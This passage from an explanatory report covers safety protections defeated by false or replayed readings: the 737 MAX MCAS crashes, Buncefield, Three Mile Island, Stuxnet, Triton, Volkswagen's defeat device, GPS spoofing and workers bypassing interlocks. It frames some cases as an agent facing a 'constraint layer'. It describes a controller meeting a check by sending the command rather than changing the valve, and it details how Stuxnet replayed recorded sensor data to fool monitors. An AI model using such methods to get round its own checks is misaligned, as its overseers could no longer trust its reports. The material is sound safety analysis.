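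The aircraft took off again the next morning with another crew. The flight recorder shows the 21-degree disagreement during the take-off run, more than two minutes before the first automatic nose-down movement. At one point, while the aircraft was losing height, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one minus 3. MCAS acted more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few activations, while the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. All 189 people on board died.

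On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right sensor's reading. The crew apparently cut power to the stabilizer's motor, but the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. Recorder data suggest that the power was back on about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots made two brief nose-up corrections, and five seconds later the automatic nose-down movement began again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

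MCAS normally stops when lowering the nose brings the measured angle of attack below a threshold. If the sensor reads far too high, its reading can stay above the threshold even in a dive. When this happened, the pilots' corrections only delayed the next activation.

Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the design requirements are. Boeing based this classification on assumptions that pilots would readily recognize the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away the extra force on the column, and would follow the memorized procedure. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to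 tragedy*. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that both crews took about eight seconds. It also describes a December 2018 simulator test in which the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot had not countered.

Before certification, Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly instead of giving MCAS a false angle-of-attack reading. The test pilots felt the nose drop and could see the trim wheel turn. They did not get the shaking control column that warns of a stall, or the airspeed and altitude warnings, all of which the false reading also produced on the accident flights. Sumwalt criticizes the hazard assessment for leaving out how these alerts might affect the pilots. A single bad sensor both triggered MCAS and distracted the pilots who were supposed to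 stop it. Similarly, a failed level sensor in a Westinghouse reactor could both cut off the feedwater and disable one of the channels meant to respond.

KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and noted that the flight manual and pilot training had not mentioned it. World of Aviation reported that Boeing's redesign makes MCAS compare both sensors. Disagreements of 21 and 59 degrees are easy to detect this way. Comparing two sensors cannot show which is wrong, but MCAS can stay off when they disagree because the aircraft can fly without it. The pilots then have no help from MCAS if the aircraft is approaching a stall. The comparison also cannot detect an error that affects both sensors equally.

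### Two protections at Buncefield that depended on each other

The same contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, maintained the gauge on Buncefield's tank 912 and supplied and installed the tank's high-level switch, and the same overworked staff relied on both, although the two devices were nominally independent.

The gauge stuck 14 times, about once a week, between 31 August 2005, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and the accident on 11 December. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, which never properly identified the cause. The Competent Authority found that the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing.

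A stuck gauge was especially dangerous because supervisors used its alarms to control filling, sometimes letting the level pass one or two of them when storage space was short. On the night of the accident, the tank overflowed about two and a half hours after the gauge last moved. The pipeline's flow was 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase, and at that rate about 1,400 cubic metres would have arrived in that time, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. The supervisors had no separate display of this pipeline's flow, and nobody told them when it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The control-room computer could fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack.

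Normally, the tank's floating lid would lift a weight hanging from the high-level switch. This raised a magnet, which triggered the alarm and shutdown. Lifting a test lever also triggered them, even with no petrol near the top. The lever also had a lower position, intended for switches that detect when a tank is nearly empty. On tank 912 this position had no use and disabled the switch. Without the padlock, the lever could fall into it after a test.

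A technician could therefore lift the lever, hear the alarm, record a successful test and leave the switch disabled. Each test was another opportunity to break the switch, although in the usual reliability calculation more frequent testing reduces the time a sensor spends broken. The test also bypassed the lid and the weight, so a pass showed only that the magnet and the alarm circuit worked.

As the gauge became less reliable, the site depended more on the switch, and one supervisor asked for a backup switch. But the switches were often out of service, which left the staff relying on the gauge. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on tank 912 did not work, yet the tank stayed in use and nobody fitted a new switch until 1 July. A busy neighbouring tank had operated without a working switch for at least nine months.

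The overflow released more than 250,000 litres of petrol before the explosion, which injured over 40 people but killed nobody. TAV Engineering, the switch's manufacturer, later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal even if a technician doesn't know what the padlock is for.

The investigators also found that everyone in the control room could change the gauge's alarm settings, though they saw no sign that this contributed to the accident. The people doing the filling could therefore have changed the limits meant to constrain them, and a separate level sensor would not have prevented that.

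### A command and its result at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should, but stayed open when the pressure fell. A lamp in the control room showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The company had installed the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

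At Three Mile Island, the reactor's emergency injection system started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the cooling system's pressure. A valve at the top of this tank had stuck open, so the level could be high while the reactor was losing water. Misled by the level, the operators feared that the system was filling completely and overrode the automatic protection, cutting the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that full injection would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open.

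More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell over an hour behind. Because the lamp seemed to show that the valve was closed, the operators disregarded other signs that it was open.

A lamp connected to the command to close a valve is accurate most of the time, so operators have good reason to trust it. But it misses every failure, because the command stays the same when the valve sticks. If a valve fails to close on 20 of 1,000 commands, the lamp is right 98% of the time but detects none of the 20 failures. IChemE's *Three Mile Island incident summary* calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy for the missing valve-position indicator.

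The same distinction applies to a fuel tank's inlet valve. The command shows what the controller requested. A switch on the valve's spindle shows whether the spindle turned, but does not detect a break between the spindle and the disc that blocks the flow. A flow meter in the pipe shows whether the fuel has stopped flowing. The flow meter can fail too, but a stuck valve does not make it read zero. At Buncefield, the red "stop" button on the control-room screen was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, so the command had no effect.

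Using the command as an input causes a further problem when the agent issues it. Suppose a constraint layer allows a pump to start only when a drain valve is shut, and it uses the controller's order to shut the valve as proof that the valve is shut. The controller can satisfy the condition by sending the order, whether or not the valve moves. A position switch or flow meter gives evidence of the valve's actual state, provided that the agent cannot change the reading.

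After the accident, NRC called for control rooms to have position indicators for these relief and safety valves, as described in its *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. One set of plant operating rules published by NRC also covers failed indicators. If staff cannot restore a relief valve's indicator within 48 hours, they must shut a block valve that isolates the relief valve, so that a leak no longer depends on the relief valve's position. If the block valve's indicator fails, they must shut that valve and check it by direct observation, or treat it as out of service.

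### A level sensor that the accident would heat

Less than three months after the Three Mile Island accident, Westinghouse told the NRC about an instrument that worked in normal conditions but could fail during the accident it was supposed to detect. The NRC issued Bulletin 79-21 in response in August 1979. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-21*, by Dean, Foley and Hennick, reprints Westinghouse's letter and records what the plants did about the bulletin.

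The instrument measures the water level in a steam generator by comparing two pressures. One comes from the water in the generator and rises with the level. The other comes from a reference leg, a pipe beside the generator that stays full of water. The smaller the difference, the higher the indicated level.

If a feedwater pipe breaks inside the reactor building, the generator loses water, and hot water and steam escape into the building. The heat expands the water in the reference leg and makes it less dense, so the leg's pressure falls. The instrument cannot distinguish this from a rise in the generator's level. The size of the error, as a fraction of the measuring range, is

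(height of leg ÷ measuring range) × (fall in the leg's water density) ÷ (density of water − density of steam in the generator).

Heating the leg from 90 to 280 degrees Fahrenheit (32 to 138 degrees Celsius) lowers the density of its water by about 65 kilograms per cubic metre. At 1,000 pounds per square inch, the water in the generator is about 705 kilograms per cubic metre denser than the steam. If the leg is 1.1 times as tall as the measuring range, the error is 1.1 × 65 ÷ 705, or about 10% of the range. Westinghouse's table also gives 10% for this temperature, and 20% for 400 degrees Fahrenheit. A generator with water at 15% of the range could therefore read 25% or more.

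A very low water level was supposed to shut down the reactor and start a backup water supply. A falsely high reading could delay or prevent both. More sensors of the same kind, or a vote among them, would not help, because the heat would affect all their reference legs.

Westinghouse recommended raising the trip limit to cover an error of up to 10%. A plant that needs to shut down at a true level of 15%, for example, would set the trip at 25%. This margin, like those that control engineers add for uncertain measurements, brings the limit closer to normal operation. For temperatures above 280 degrees Fahrenheit, the company relied on pressure in the reactor building, because its analyses showed that a high-pressure signal would come before the building got that hot. A broken pipe raises this pressure toward its trip limit but moves the level reading away from the level limit.

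The false reading would also matter after the shutdown, when operators use the level to decide how much water to add. The NRC told plants to include the possible error in their emergency procedures. Westinghouse warned separately that water in the reference leg might boil if a generator lost pressure, briefly causing a large error.

This case is based on calculation, so it gives no evidence of how often the fault would have caused an accident. It shows that engineers can find such a fault in advance by working out how an accident would affect the instruments. Boeing skipped that step in its simulator test, moving the stabilizer without reproducing the false angle reading.

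### Near misses and missing rates

Investigators can reconstruct in great detail how an accident happened. The Lion Air flight recorder preserved the two sensor readings, the stabilizer's position and every correction the pilots made, so the sequence from false angle reading to nose-down movement is not in serious doubt. Conclusions about what would have prevented an accident require more judgement, though physical calculations and simulator tests can support them.

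All four accidents had precursors. The Lion Air aircraft had survived the same sensor error on its previous flight, and it crashed more than four months before the Ethiopian one. Buncefield's gauge had stuck repeatedly without an overflow. At the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection, as also happened later at Three Mile Island. The reactor was at only 9% power, and operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel, but no warning about the correct response reached the other plants.

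Such precursors show that a fault does not always lead to disaster, but they don't show how likely it is to do so. Investigators looked for them because an accident had happened or seemed possible, and similar faults at places with no accident may have left no record. KNKT warns that its reports may mislead if used for purposes other than safety, and estimating a failure rate from them would clearly be such a use.

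WASH-1400, a 1974 study of reactor safety, analysed equipment failures and human errors that could lead to reactor accidents. The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected during the more than 400 reactor-years that American plants had already operated. The accident itself gives only a rough estimate of the rate, because one event in 400 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about one in 70 and one in 16,000 reactor-years.

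To estimate how often a faulty reading leads to an accident, an analyst also needs records of the faults that did no harm. Buncefield's electronic defect log could have provided these records for the tank gauge, but the supervisors did not enter the gauge's 14 failures.

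## Attacks and frauds that falsified what a safety check measured

The protections at Buncefield and on the 737 MAX received false readings by accident, but saboteurs deliberately fed false readings to a protection system at an Iranian uranium plant. Volkswagen made its diesel cars behave differently while regulators measured them. Armed forces now broadcast false satellite navigation signals that set off terrain warnings in passing airliners. In a related attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, intruders targeted the safety system's program instead of its readings.

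### Stuxnet and the centrifuge protection system

Stuxnet was malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant ran thousands of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. Stuxnet is best known for changing the centrifuges' speed, but an earlier version, in circulation by 2007, attacked the system that protected them from excess pressure. Langner (2013) reconstructed that attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, using the code and pictures of the plant on Iranian television.

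Iran's centrifuges broke down often. The plant connected them in cascades of 164, each with 15 stages, and a Cascade Protection System kept a cascade running when individual machines failed. Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast shut-off valves. If a centrifuge began to shake, the system closed that centrifuge's valves, and technicians could replace the machine while the others kept working. But closing off several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure in the rest, and the rotors tolerate very little extra pressure. Each stage therefore also had an exhaust valve, which a pressure controller opened when its sensor read above a set limit.

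A larger industrial controller ran the protection system for up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Stuxnet inserted its code between this controller's ordinary program and the electrical input and output signals. It let the signals through unchanged for about a month, until the cascades had been running steadily. Then it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and fed the recording to the ordinary program in an endless loop. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 analysis for the security company Symantec, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found the same step in the code, which took 21 snapshots one second apart.

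While the loop played, the attack used shut-off valves, which are meant to protect a cascade from one failing centrifuge, to damage the whole cascade. It closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade. This closed off the two stages at each end, where gas normally leaves, but the attack left the stage where gas enters fully open. Gas kept flowing in and could not get out, so the pressure rose in the remaining 54 centrifuges.

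The ordinary protection program kept running. It compared its readings with the right limits, but the readings had been recorded before the attack. Even if it had ordered a valve to move, nothing would have happened, because the attack code had also cut the program off from the outputs. The control-room screens took their values from the same controller, so the operators and any software alarms received the same recording. In *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (revised German edition, 2017), Langner considers the faked screens, which drew much press attention, far less important than the false values inside the controller, where the protection failed.

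The attackers also had to get past the exhaust valves, whose pressure controllers had their own sensors and acted without the main controller. Langner thinks the attackers changed the calibration, the stored correction that converts a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure. A false calibration can convert every signal to a normal pressure, so that the exhaust valve never opens. The main controller could also have held the valves shut directly, but each pressure controller had a display, where a technician would have noticed the pressure climbing. With a false calibration, the display looked normal too. The wrong tank height in the overfill example has the same effect.

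If Langner is right, the main controller could rewrite the pressure controllers' settings, so they were not an independent second layer, even though they were separate devices with separate sensors and would have looked independent on a drawing. A spring-loaded relief valve or a mechanical gauge would have had no settings that the main controller could rewrite.

Control theorists later worked out that a replay like this passes a residual test and that a watermark can expose it. A simpler check might also have worked. McDonald and colleagues found that the attack could wait just over two hours for the pressure to build. In that time, a 21-second loop repeats about 350 times. Real pressure readings contain noise that does not repeat exactly, so a separate computer that compared each stretch of data with earlier ones could have found the loop if it stored the readings precisely enough. An attacker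 who expected this check could record for longer or add fresh noise.

The attackers designed the attack to stop before it wrecked a cascade. One condition for stopping was that pressure near the feed stage exceeded five times the expected value. Langner infers that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early, so that Iranian engineers would blame unreliable equipment. He estimates that hiding the attack accounted for well over half of Stuxnet's development cost.

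The later version, from 2009, raised the rotor speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed the rotors almost to a standstill before speeding them up again. Langner found that it suspended the normal control program, and did not replay recorded readings as many accounts say. Any screen monitoring the speed would then have kept showing the last value in the controller's memory. Because rotor speed is normally constant, a frozen value would have looked right. The frozen level gauge at Buncefield was easier to doubt in principle, because petrol was flowing into the tank and the level should have been rising.

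### Which parts of the Stuxnet account are inferred

Langner's team and Symantec's both found the recording and replay in the code, so that part is well established. But Langner calls the false calibration an assumption, although the code does show the main controller manipulating the smaller ones.

The code identifies valves and sensors by labels, and analysts have to work out what each label refers to in the plant. McDonald and colleagues thought that a group of "auxiliary valves" controlled the flow into and out of the stages. The Langner Group, Langner's consultancy, studied a control-room screen in footage from 2010 and concluded that the first fifteen were exhaust valves that relieve excess pressure. Which reading is correct determines whether the attack had to defeat a second layer of protection.

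The damage is the least certain part of the account. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates that the attack could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or 18%, if those in the feed stage survived. A similar share of the plant's centrifuges, up to 20%, crashed early in its operation, but the Institute notes that incompetent operation could also explain the crashes. International inspectors found extra uranium in the tanks that receive gas from the exhaust line. Langner takes this as a sign that the attack had some effect, though the plant's ordinary problems also sent gas there. McDonald and colleagues leave open whether the attack succeeded, and there is no public record of how many controllers it infected.

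### Triton and the safety controller's program

In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, their malware made it possible to replace the controllers' logic. Most researchers now call the malware Triton.

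The plant shut down in June 2017, and its owners blamed a mechanical fault. When more safety systems tripped in August, the owners called in investigators, who found the malware, according to a press article that InfoSec News reposted. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the safe shutdown to a failed validation of the controller's code. Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye* (2018) reported that the attackers had apparently made a mistake, and that investigators found nothing designed to cause physical damage. The intruders may have meant to disable the protection and then attack the process, but they had not carried out that second attack.

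An attack on the logic, such as raising the tank trip's limit, can leave every sensor reading accurate. Extra sensors would not help, because the altered program could ignore them. The plant can compare the program with an approved copy and can also use controllers that reject any program without a valid signature. Some controllers load new logic only after someone turns a physical key. Keeping intruders off the network that connects the safety controllers also helps. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) warned after the attack that someone with access to this network could load and run malicious code.

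Checks on the program do not detect false inputs. The plant needs an independent measurement or a mechanical device, such as a relief valve, to protect against them.

Stuxnet combined the two kinds of attack. It added code to a controller to falsify the inputs to the controller's existing program. An engineer who compared only the existing program with its approved copy would have found no difference. A full inventory of the controller's code could have revealed the addition, but an attacker can also falsify the inputs to a check on the code. Stuxnet had infected the computers that engineers used to program the controllers and intercepted communication between the two, so the engineer would have needed a clean computer to find the added code.

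The controllers that Triton attacked shut the plant down because they detected an inconsistency and treated it as dangerous, but well-chosen false inputs produce no inconsistency to detect. A shutdown also protects the plant only until somebody restarts it. After the June shutdown, the owners restarted the plant while its safety system was still under attack.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

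US regulators limit the nitrogen oxides a diesel car may emit. They check this by running the car on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The instruments that tested Volkswagen's diesels were accurate. But the US Environmental Protection Agency explained in a September 2015 notice to the company that the engine software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a test was under way. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn through the standard speeds while the steering wheel hardly moves. The software turned the emission controls fully on when the signals matched a test and reduced them on the road.

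The company gained because, depending on the model, full emission control uses more fuel or more of a urea solution that owners have to refill, and it can wear out parts of the exhaust system sooner.

Volkswagen controlled how its cars behaved under the only conditions in which regulators measured them, so accurate laboratory results revealed almost nothing about emissions on the road. It did not need to tamper with the regulators' instruments, and calibrating them better would not have exposed the fraud, just as a more accurate thermostat would still give the wrong room temperature if an office worker put a cold pack on it.

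Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between the cars' laboratory and road emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned them to test three diesel cars sold in the United States. They fitted the cars with portable exhaust analysers and drove them in ordinary traffic. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit of 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the limit in a California regulator's laboratory.

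The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed at or below the emissions limit on the road, except on a hilly rural route, so neither the portable equipment nor normal traffic was likely to explain the Volkswagens' results. Because cars of the same model run the same software, a sample of three cars was more informative here than it would be for estimating how often a mechanical part fails.

The measurements could not show why the emissions were high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and began a recall in December 2014 to update the software. California's regulators retested the cars and found emissions still above the limit. The company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to defeat the test, but only after the California regulators and the federal agency had threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.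 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

The university's test measured the same gas as the official test. It was independent mainly because it took place where and when the software did not detect a test. The European Union began requiring on-road tests with portable analysers for new car models in 2017. These tests need some variation that the manufacturer cannot predict, because software could also detect a fixed route.

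### False positions and terrain warnings

An aircraft's satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from GPS and similar systems. These signals are very weak when they reach the aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or send imitations that the receiver accepts as real (spoofing), which makes it calculate a wrong position, height or time. Much of the interference comes from areas around conflict zones, where armed forces use it against drones and guided weapons, and the airliners it affects are usually not the intended targets.

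Jamming a satellite navigation signal makes the reading disappear, which the crew usually notices at once, while spoofing leaves a plausible reading in place. For this reason, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, considers spoofing the greater safety risk in its guidance *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), revised in July. No cockpit alert shows whether a signal is being jammed or spoofed.

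The terrain awareness and warning system, which helps keep aircraft from flying into the ground, uses the position. Its predictive part compares the aircraft's position, height and path with a stored terrain map and issues a "pull up" command if the path leads into the ground. An airliner might be descending through 1,500 metres over a flat coast when a false signal places it 80 kilometres inland among mountains 2,000 metres high. The map and the comparison are both correct, and an aircraft there at that height would be in danger, so the system commands a climb.

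The error can also leave an aircraft near a mountain without a predictive warning if its receiver gives a position over the sea. Other terrain warnings use a radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below, but they give less notice of steep ground ahead.

EASA describes false "pull up" alerts during cruise, descent, approach and landing. In some cases, crews climbed steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. These alerts take priority over warnings about other traffic, so one false position can send an aircraft towards another and suppress the warning that should prevent a collision. The false angle reading on the 737 MAX had a similar double effect.

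False positions can also persist after an aircraft has left the affected area, including during the approach to its destination. The same signals can feed the navigation display, the clock and the position the aircraft broadcasts, so those may all be wrong together. EASA therefore asks manufacturers to assess what happens when interference affects several systems at once (a common-cause analysis).

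Counts of GPS interference differ widely. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cited 36,253 interference events that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, recorded from January 2023 through September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. A separate workgroup estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month, about 24 times as many. Events and flights are different units, and many spoofed flights probably never enter an official record.

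The International Air Transport Association found that losses of GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to African Pilot's *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* (2025). But signal loss is more typical of jamming than of spoofing, and the figure doesn't cover false terrain warnings or how crews responded to them.

### When crews stop trusting a warning

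Many aircraft have a switch that turns off the predictive terrain warnings. Pilots need it in situations such as landing at an airport missing from the terrain map, and it also stops the false alerts that spoofing causes. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight operations staff, warned in 2024 that repeated false alerts were eroding crews' trust in the system. A crew that switches off the warnings also loses the genuine ones, and may forget to switch the warnings back on.

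Suppose that in an affected region a crew receives a false warning on one flight in 1,000 and a genuine one on one flight in a million. Only about one warning in 1,000 is genuine, so a crew that ignores them all will almost always be right. But if ignoring a genuine warning leads to a crash, obeying every warning is still safer unless a needless climb has more than about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an equally bad accident. Experience misleads the crew, because each warning it ignores without harm seems to confirm that the system is useless.

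An independent measurement can help the crew decide which warnings to dismiss. A barometric altimeter works from air pressure, so it does not need satellites. If it reads 11,000 metres, the aircraft is above every mountain on Earth, and the crew can safely dismiss a terrain warning. On a night approach at 1,500 metres, the crew also needs the aircraft's position to know what ground is nearby. Radio beacons on the ground can provide that position without satellites.

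EASA's 2026 guidance follows the same principle. It advises crews to monitor their position with ground-based aids where possible and to compare satellite time with another clock. It also advises operators to check, before flying into an affected area, that any system standing in for a broken one does not rely on satellite signals. EASA asks air traffic authorities to keep enough ground beacons running to make this possible. The recommendations are not mandatory because the agency does not currently consider the problem an unsafe condition that warrants a binding directive.

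Crews and controllers also need to know what to expect of each other when a false alert sounds. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (February 2026), from EASA and the European air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, lists common procedures for false terrain alerts as a task for 2026. The plan assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future and that manufacturers cannot fix every type of aircraft in the short term. A receiver standard in preparation would require equipment to recover once the aircraft leaves the affected area.

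*Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and possible remedies. The agency also lacked a defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

An attacker can also get past a safety constraint by making staff lose trust in it. Someone who cannot make a sensor read low could make it read high repeatedly, until staff bypass the automatic shutdown. Spoofed satellite signals can have this effect on airliners, though nobody has shown that the forces sending them intend it. Designers therefore have to treat false alarms as a safety problem, even when each one causes only a needless climb or shutdown.

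### How the cases came to light

Someone submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but analysts did not recognize it until years later, after the less carefully hidden version had led them to look. Triton's attackers accidentally triggered a shutdown of the plant where they were trying to stay hidden. Volkswagen's software came to light because researchers tested its cars on the road. This list would omit an attacker who made no such mistake or a manufacturer whose cars nobody tested that way.

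Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) reports researchers' findings on malware that someone, probably in the United States, deployed against Iran years before Stuxnet. The malware altered the results of programs that perform precise calculations and simulate physical processes. According to SecurityWeek, it could also spread to other computers on the same network, so engineers would not discover the sabotage by repeating a calculation on a neighbouring machine, whose result would not be independent.

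These cases are very little evidence of how common such attacks are, and they probably over-represent careless attackers. For example, if ten careful groups and ten careless ones falsified safety readings, and investigators discovered one of the careful attacks and nine of the careless ones, careless groups would account for 90% of the known cases but only half of the attacks. A designer who tested defences only against known cases would be preparing mainly for careless attackers, who are easier to defend against.

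However, a single case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Stuxnet reached equipment that had no internet connection, most likely through the laptops and USB sticks of contractors with legitimate access. Triton's attackers got into a safety controller that was supposed to remain trustworthy when the rest of the plant failed. A company that leaves either kind of attack out of its safety analysis now needs a specific reason why its plant is different.

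Interference with satellite navigation is easier to count because aircraft can log it on every flight. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records which symptoms of interference an aircraft experienced and where, and sends the data to Boeing. Such records include flights on which nothing went wrong, data that accident investigators usually lack. To estimate the danger from false terrain warnings, analysts would also have to match the records with whether the warning system was switched on and how the crew responded to any warning.

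## Surveys of workers who defeat machine interlocks

Many factory machines stop when someone opens the guard around their moving parts. Workers sometimes disable this protection to finish a job faster or to see what the machine is doing. German accident statistics do not list such cases separately, so the best figures come from two surveys by the country's workplace accident insurers, whose umbrella organisation is the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV).

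### How an open guard reads as closed

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the international standard ISO 14119, defines an interlocking guard as one that prevents dangerous movements until it is closed and triggers a stop if someone opens it while the machine is running. In a common design, a metal tongue (the "actuator" in the standard) on the door slides into a switch on the machine's frame when the door closes. Opening the door pulls the tongue out and stops the machine.

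The switch detects only the tongue, so a worker who plugs in a spare one can run the machine with the door open, even though the switch, wiring and control logic all work correctly. The worker is the agent, and the interlock is the constraint layer. The worker does not need a password or a model of the machine, because the job already involves opening and closing the guard and using a screwdriver.

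Spare tongues are easy to get. According to DGUV's 2006 report, switch manufacturers privately told researchers that they sell far more tongues than switches, though replacements for broken tongues may explain some of the difference. Among 126 descriptions of how someone had defeated a safeguard, 32% involved unscrewing the door's own tongue and plugging it into the switch, 18% bridging the switch with some other object, 17% removing the switch from its mounting, and only 6% using a spare tongue. Defeating a safeguard took 12 minutes on average. In about 90% of the cases examined, workers could quickly undo the change, for instance before an inspection.

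### What the 37% counts

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) summarizes the two-part 2006 study in English. In the first part, 940 people completed a short questionnaire in 2004, many of them at the insurers' training centres. About 65% were safety specialists or inspectors who visit companies for the insurers. In the second, inspectors documented 202 machines with defeated safeguards in metalworking companies.

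A press release on DGUV's website gives the study's best-known result in the wrong unit. It states that at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines were affected, but the questionnaire, reprinted in the report's appendix, asked what percentage of protective devices workers had defeated. The average answers were 14.1% permanently and 22.7% temporarily, or 36.8% together. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006), by Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, who worked on the study, also gives the figures for protective devices.

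A survey's percentage depends on whether it counts safeguards or machines, because one machine can have several safeguards. In a workshop with ten machines and three guards on each, 11 defeated guards would be 37% of the guards, but they could be on anywhere from four machines (40%) to all ten (100%).

The insurers' research institute, IFA, ran a second survey from 2020 to 2022 that did ask about machines. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards temporarily on 17.2% of machines and permanently on 10%, a total of 27.2%. The estimated total was 39.6% in wood and metal companies and 22.4% in the chemical and raw materials industry.

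The totals of 37% and 27% don't establish that defeating became less common, because the first survey was about metalworking and the second covered all sectors. In the second survey, 57.3% of respondents believed that it had become less common over the previous decade. The closest comparison is between 37% of devices in metalworking and 39.6% of machines in wood and metal. If each machine has three devices, 39.6% of machines could mean anything from 13% to 40% of devices, so the rate may have fallen a lot or not at all.

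### Estimates by people who chose to answer

Both surveys relied on respondents' impressions rather than counts of machines, and the estimates varied widely. In 2004, the standard deviation of the estimates for temporary defeats was 20 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Company safety specialists put the total at 32%, and the insurers' inspectors put it at 38%. The specialists know their own machines better but may be reluctant to criticize their employer, while the inspectors may mainly remember the worst workshops they have visited.

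IFA recruited respondents for the later survey through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. People who had seen the problem were probably more likely to take part, which would push the estimates up. The averages also give each respondent equal weight. Suppose safeguards are defeated on three of the five machines at one respondent's company and on 50 of the 500 at another's. The average of the two answers is 35%, but only 53 of the 505 machines, or about 10%, are affected.

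The 202 documented machines are firmer evidence that safeguards are defeated, on newer machines as well as old ones. Of the machines whose year of manufacture inspectors knew, 58% dated from 1995 or later. These cases cannot show how common the practice is, because inspectors filled in the form only after finding a defeated safeguard or hearing about one from staff. Inspectors were also more likely to notice a plugged switch than altered software.

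### What workers gain

In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearing among the tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards. Setup and adjustment followed at 52.1%, and repair at 51.1%. All of these tasks may require a worker to watch the machine move at close range, which a closed guard can prevent.

Of the 202 machines in the 2006 study, 100 had safeguards that workers had defeated for automatic operation. On 60 of those machines, workers had no safe way to do the manual work that production required. For example, a worker may have to sand a part on an automatic lathe, but the setup mode, which is meant for work with the door open, turns the part too slowly. The worker then defeats the door switch and uses automatic mode.

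Clearing a fault with the safeguard in place would take 59% longer on average, according to the study's 68 answers. That average is sensitive to extreme answers, because at least one person answered 600%, which alone adds almost 9 percentage points. Even so, a worker who clears several faults per shift has a reason to leave the tongue in the switch. In 69% of cases, workers who had defeated a safeguard for a particular task did not restore it for automatic operation. Leaving it defeated also endangers colleagues who don't know that the machine will keep running when they open the door.

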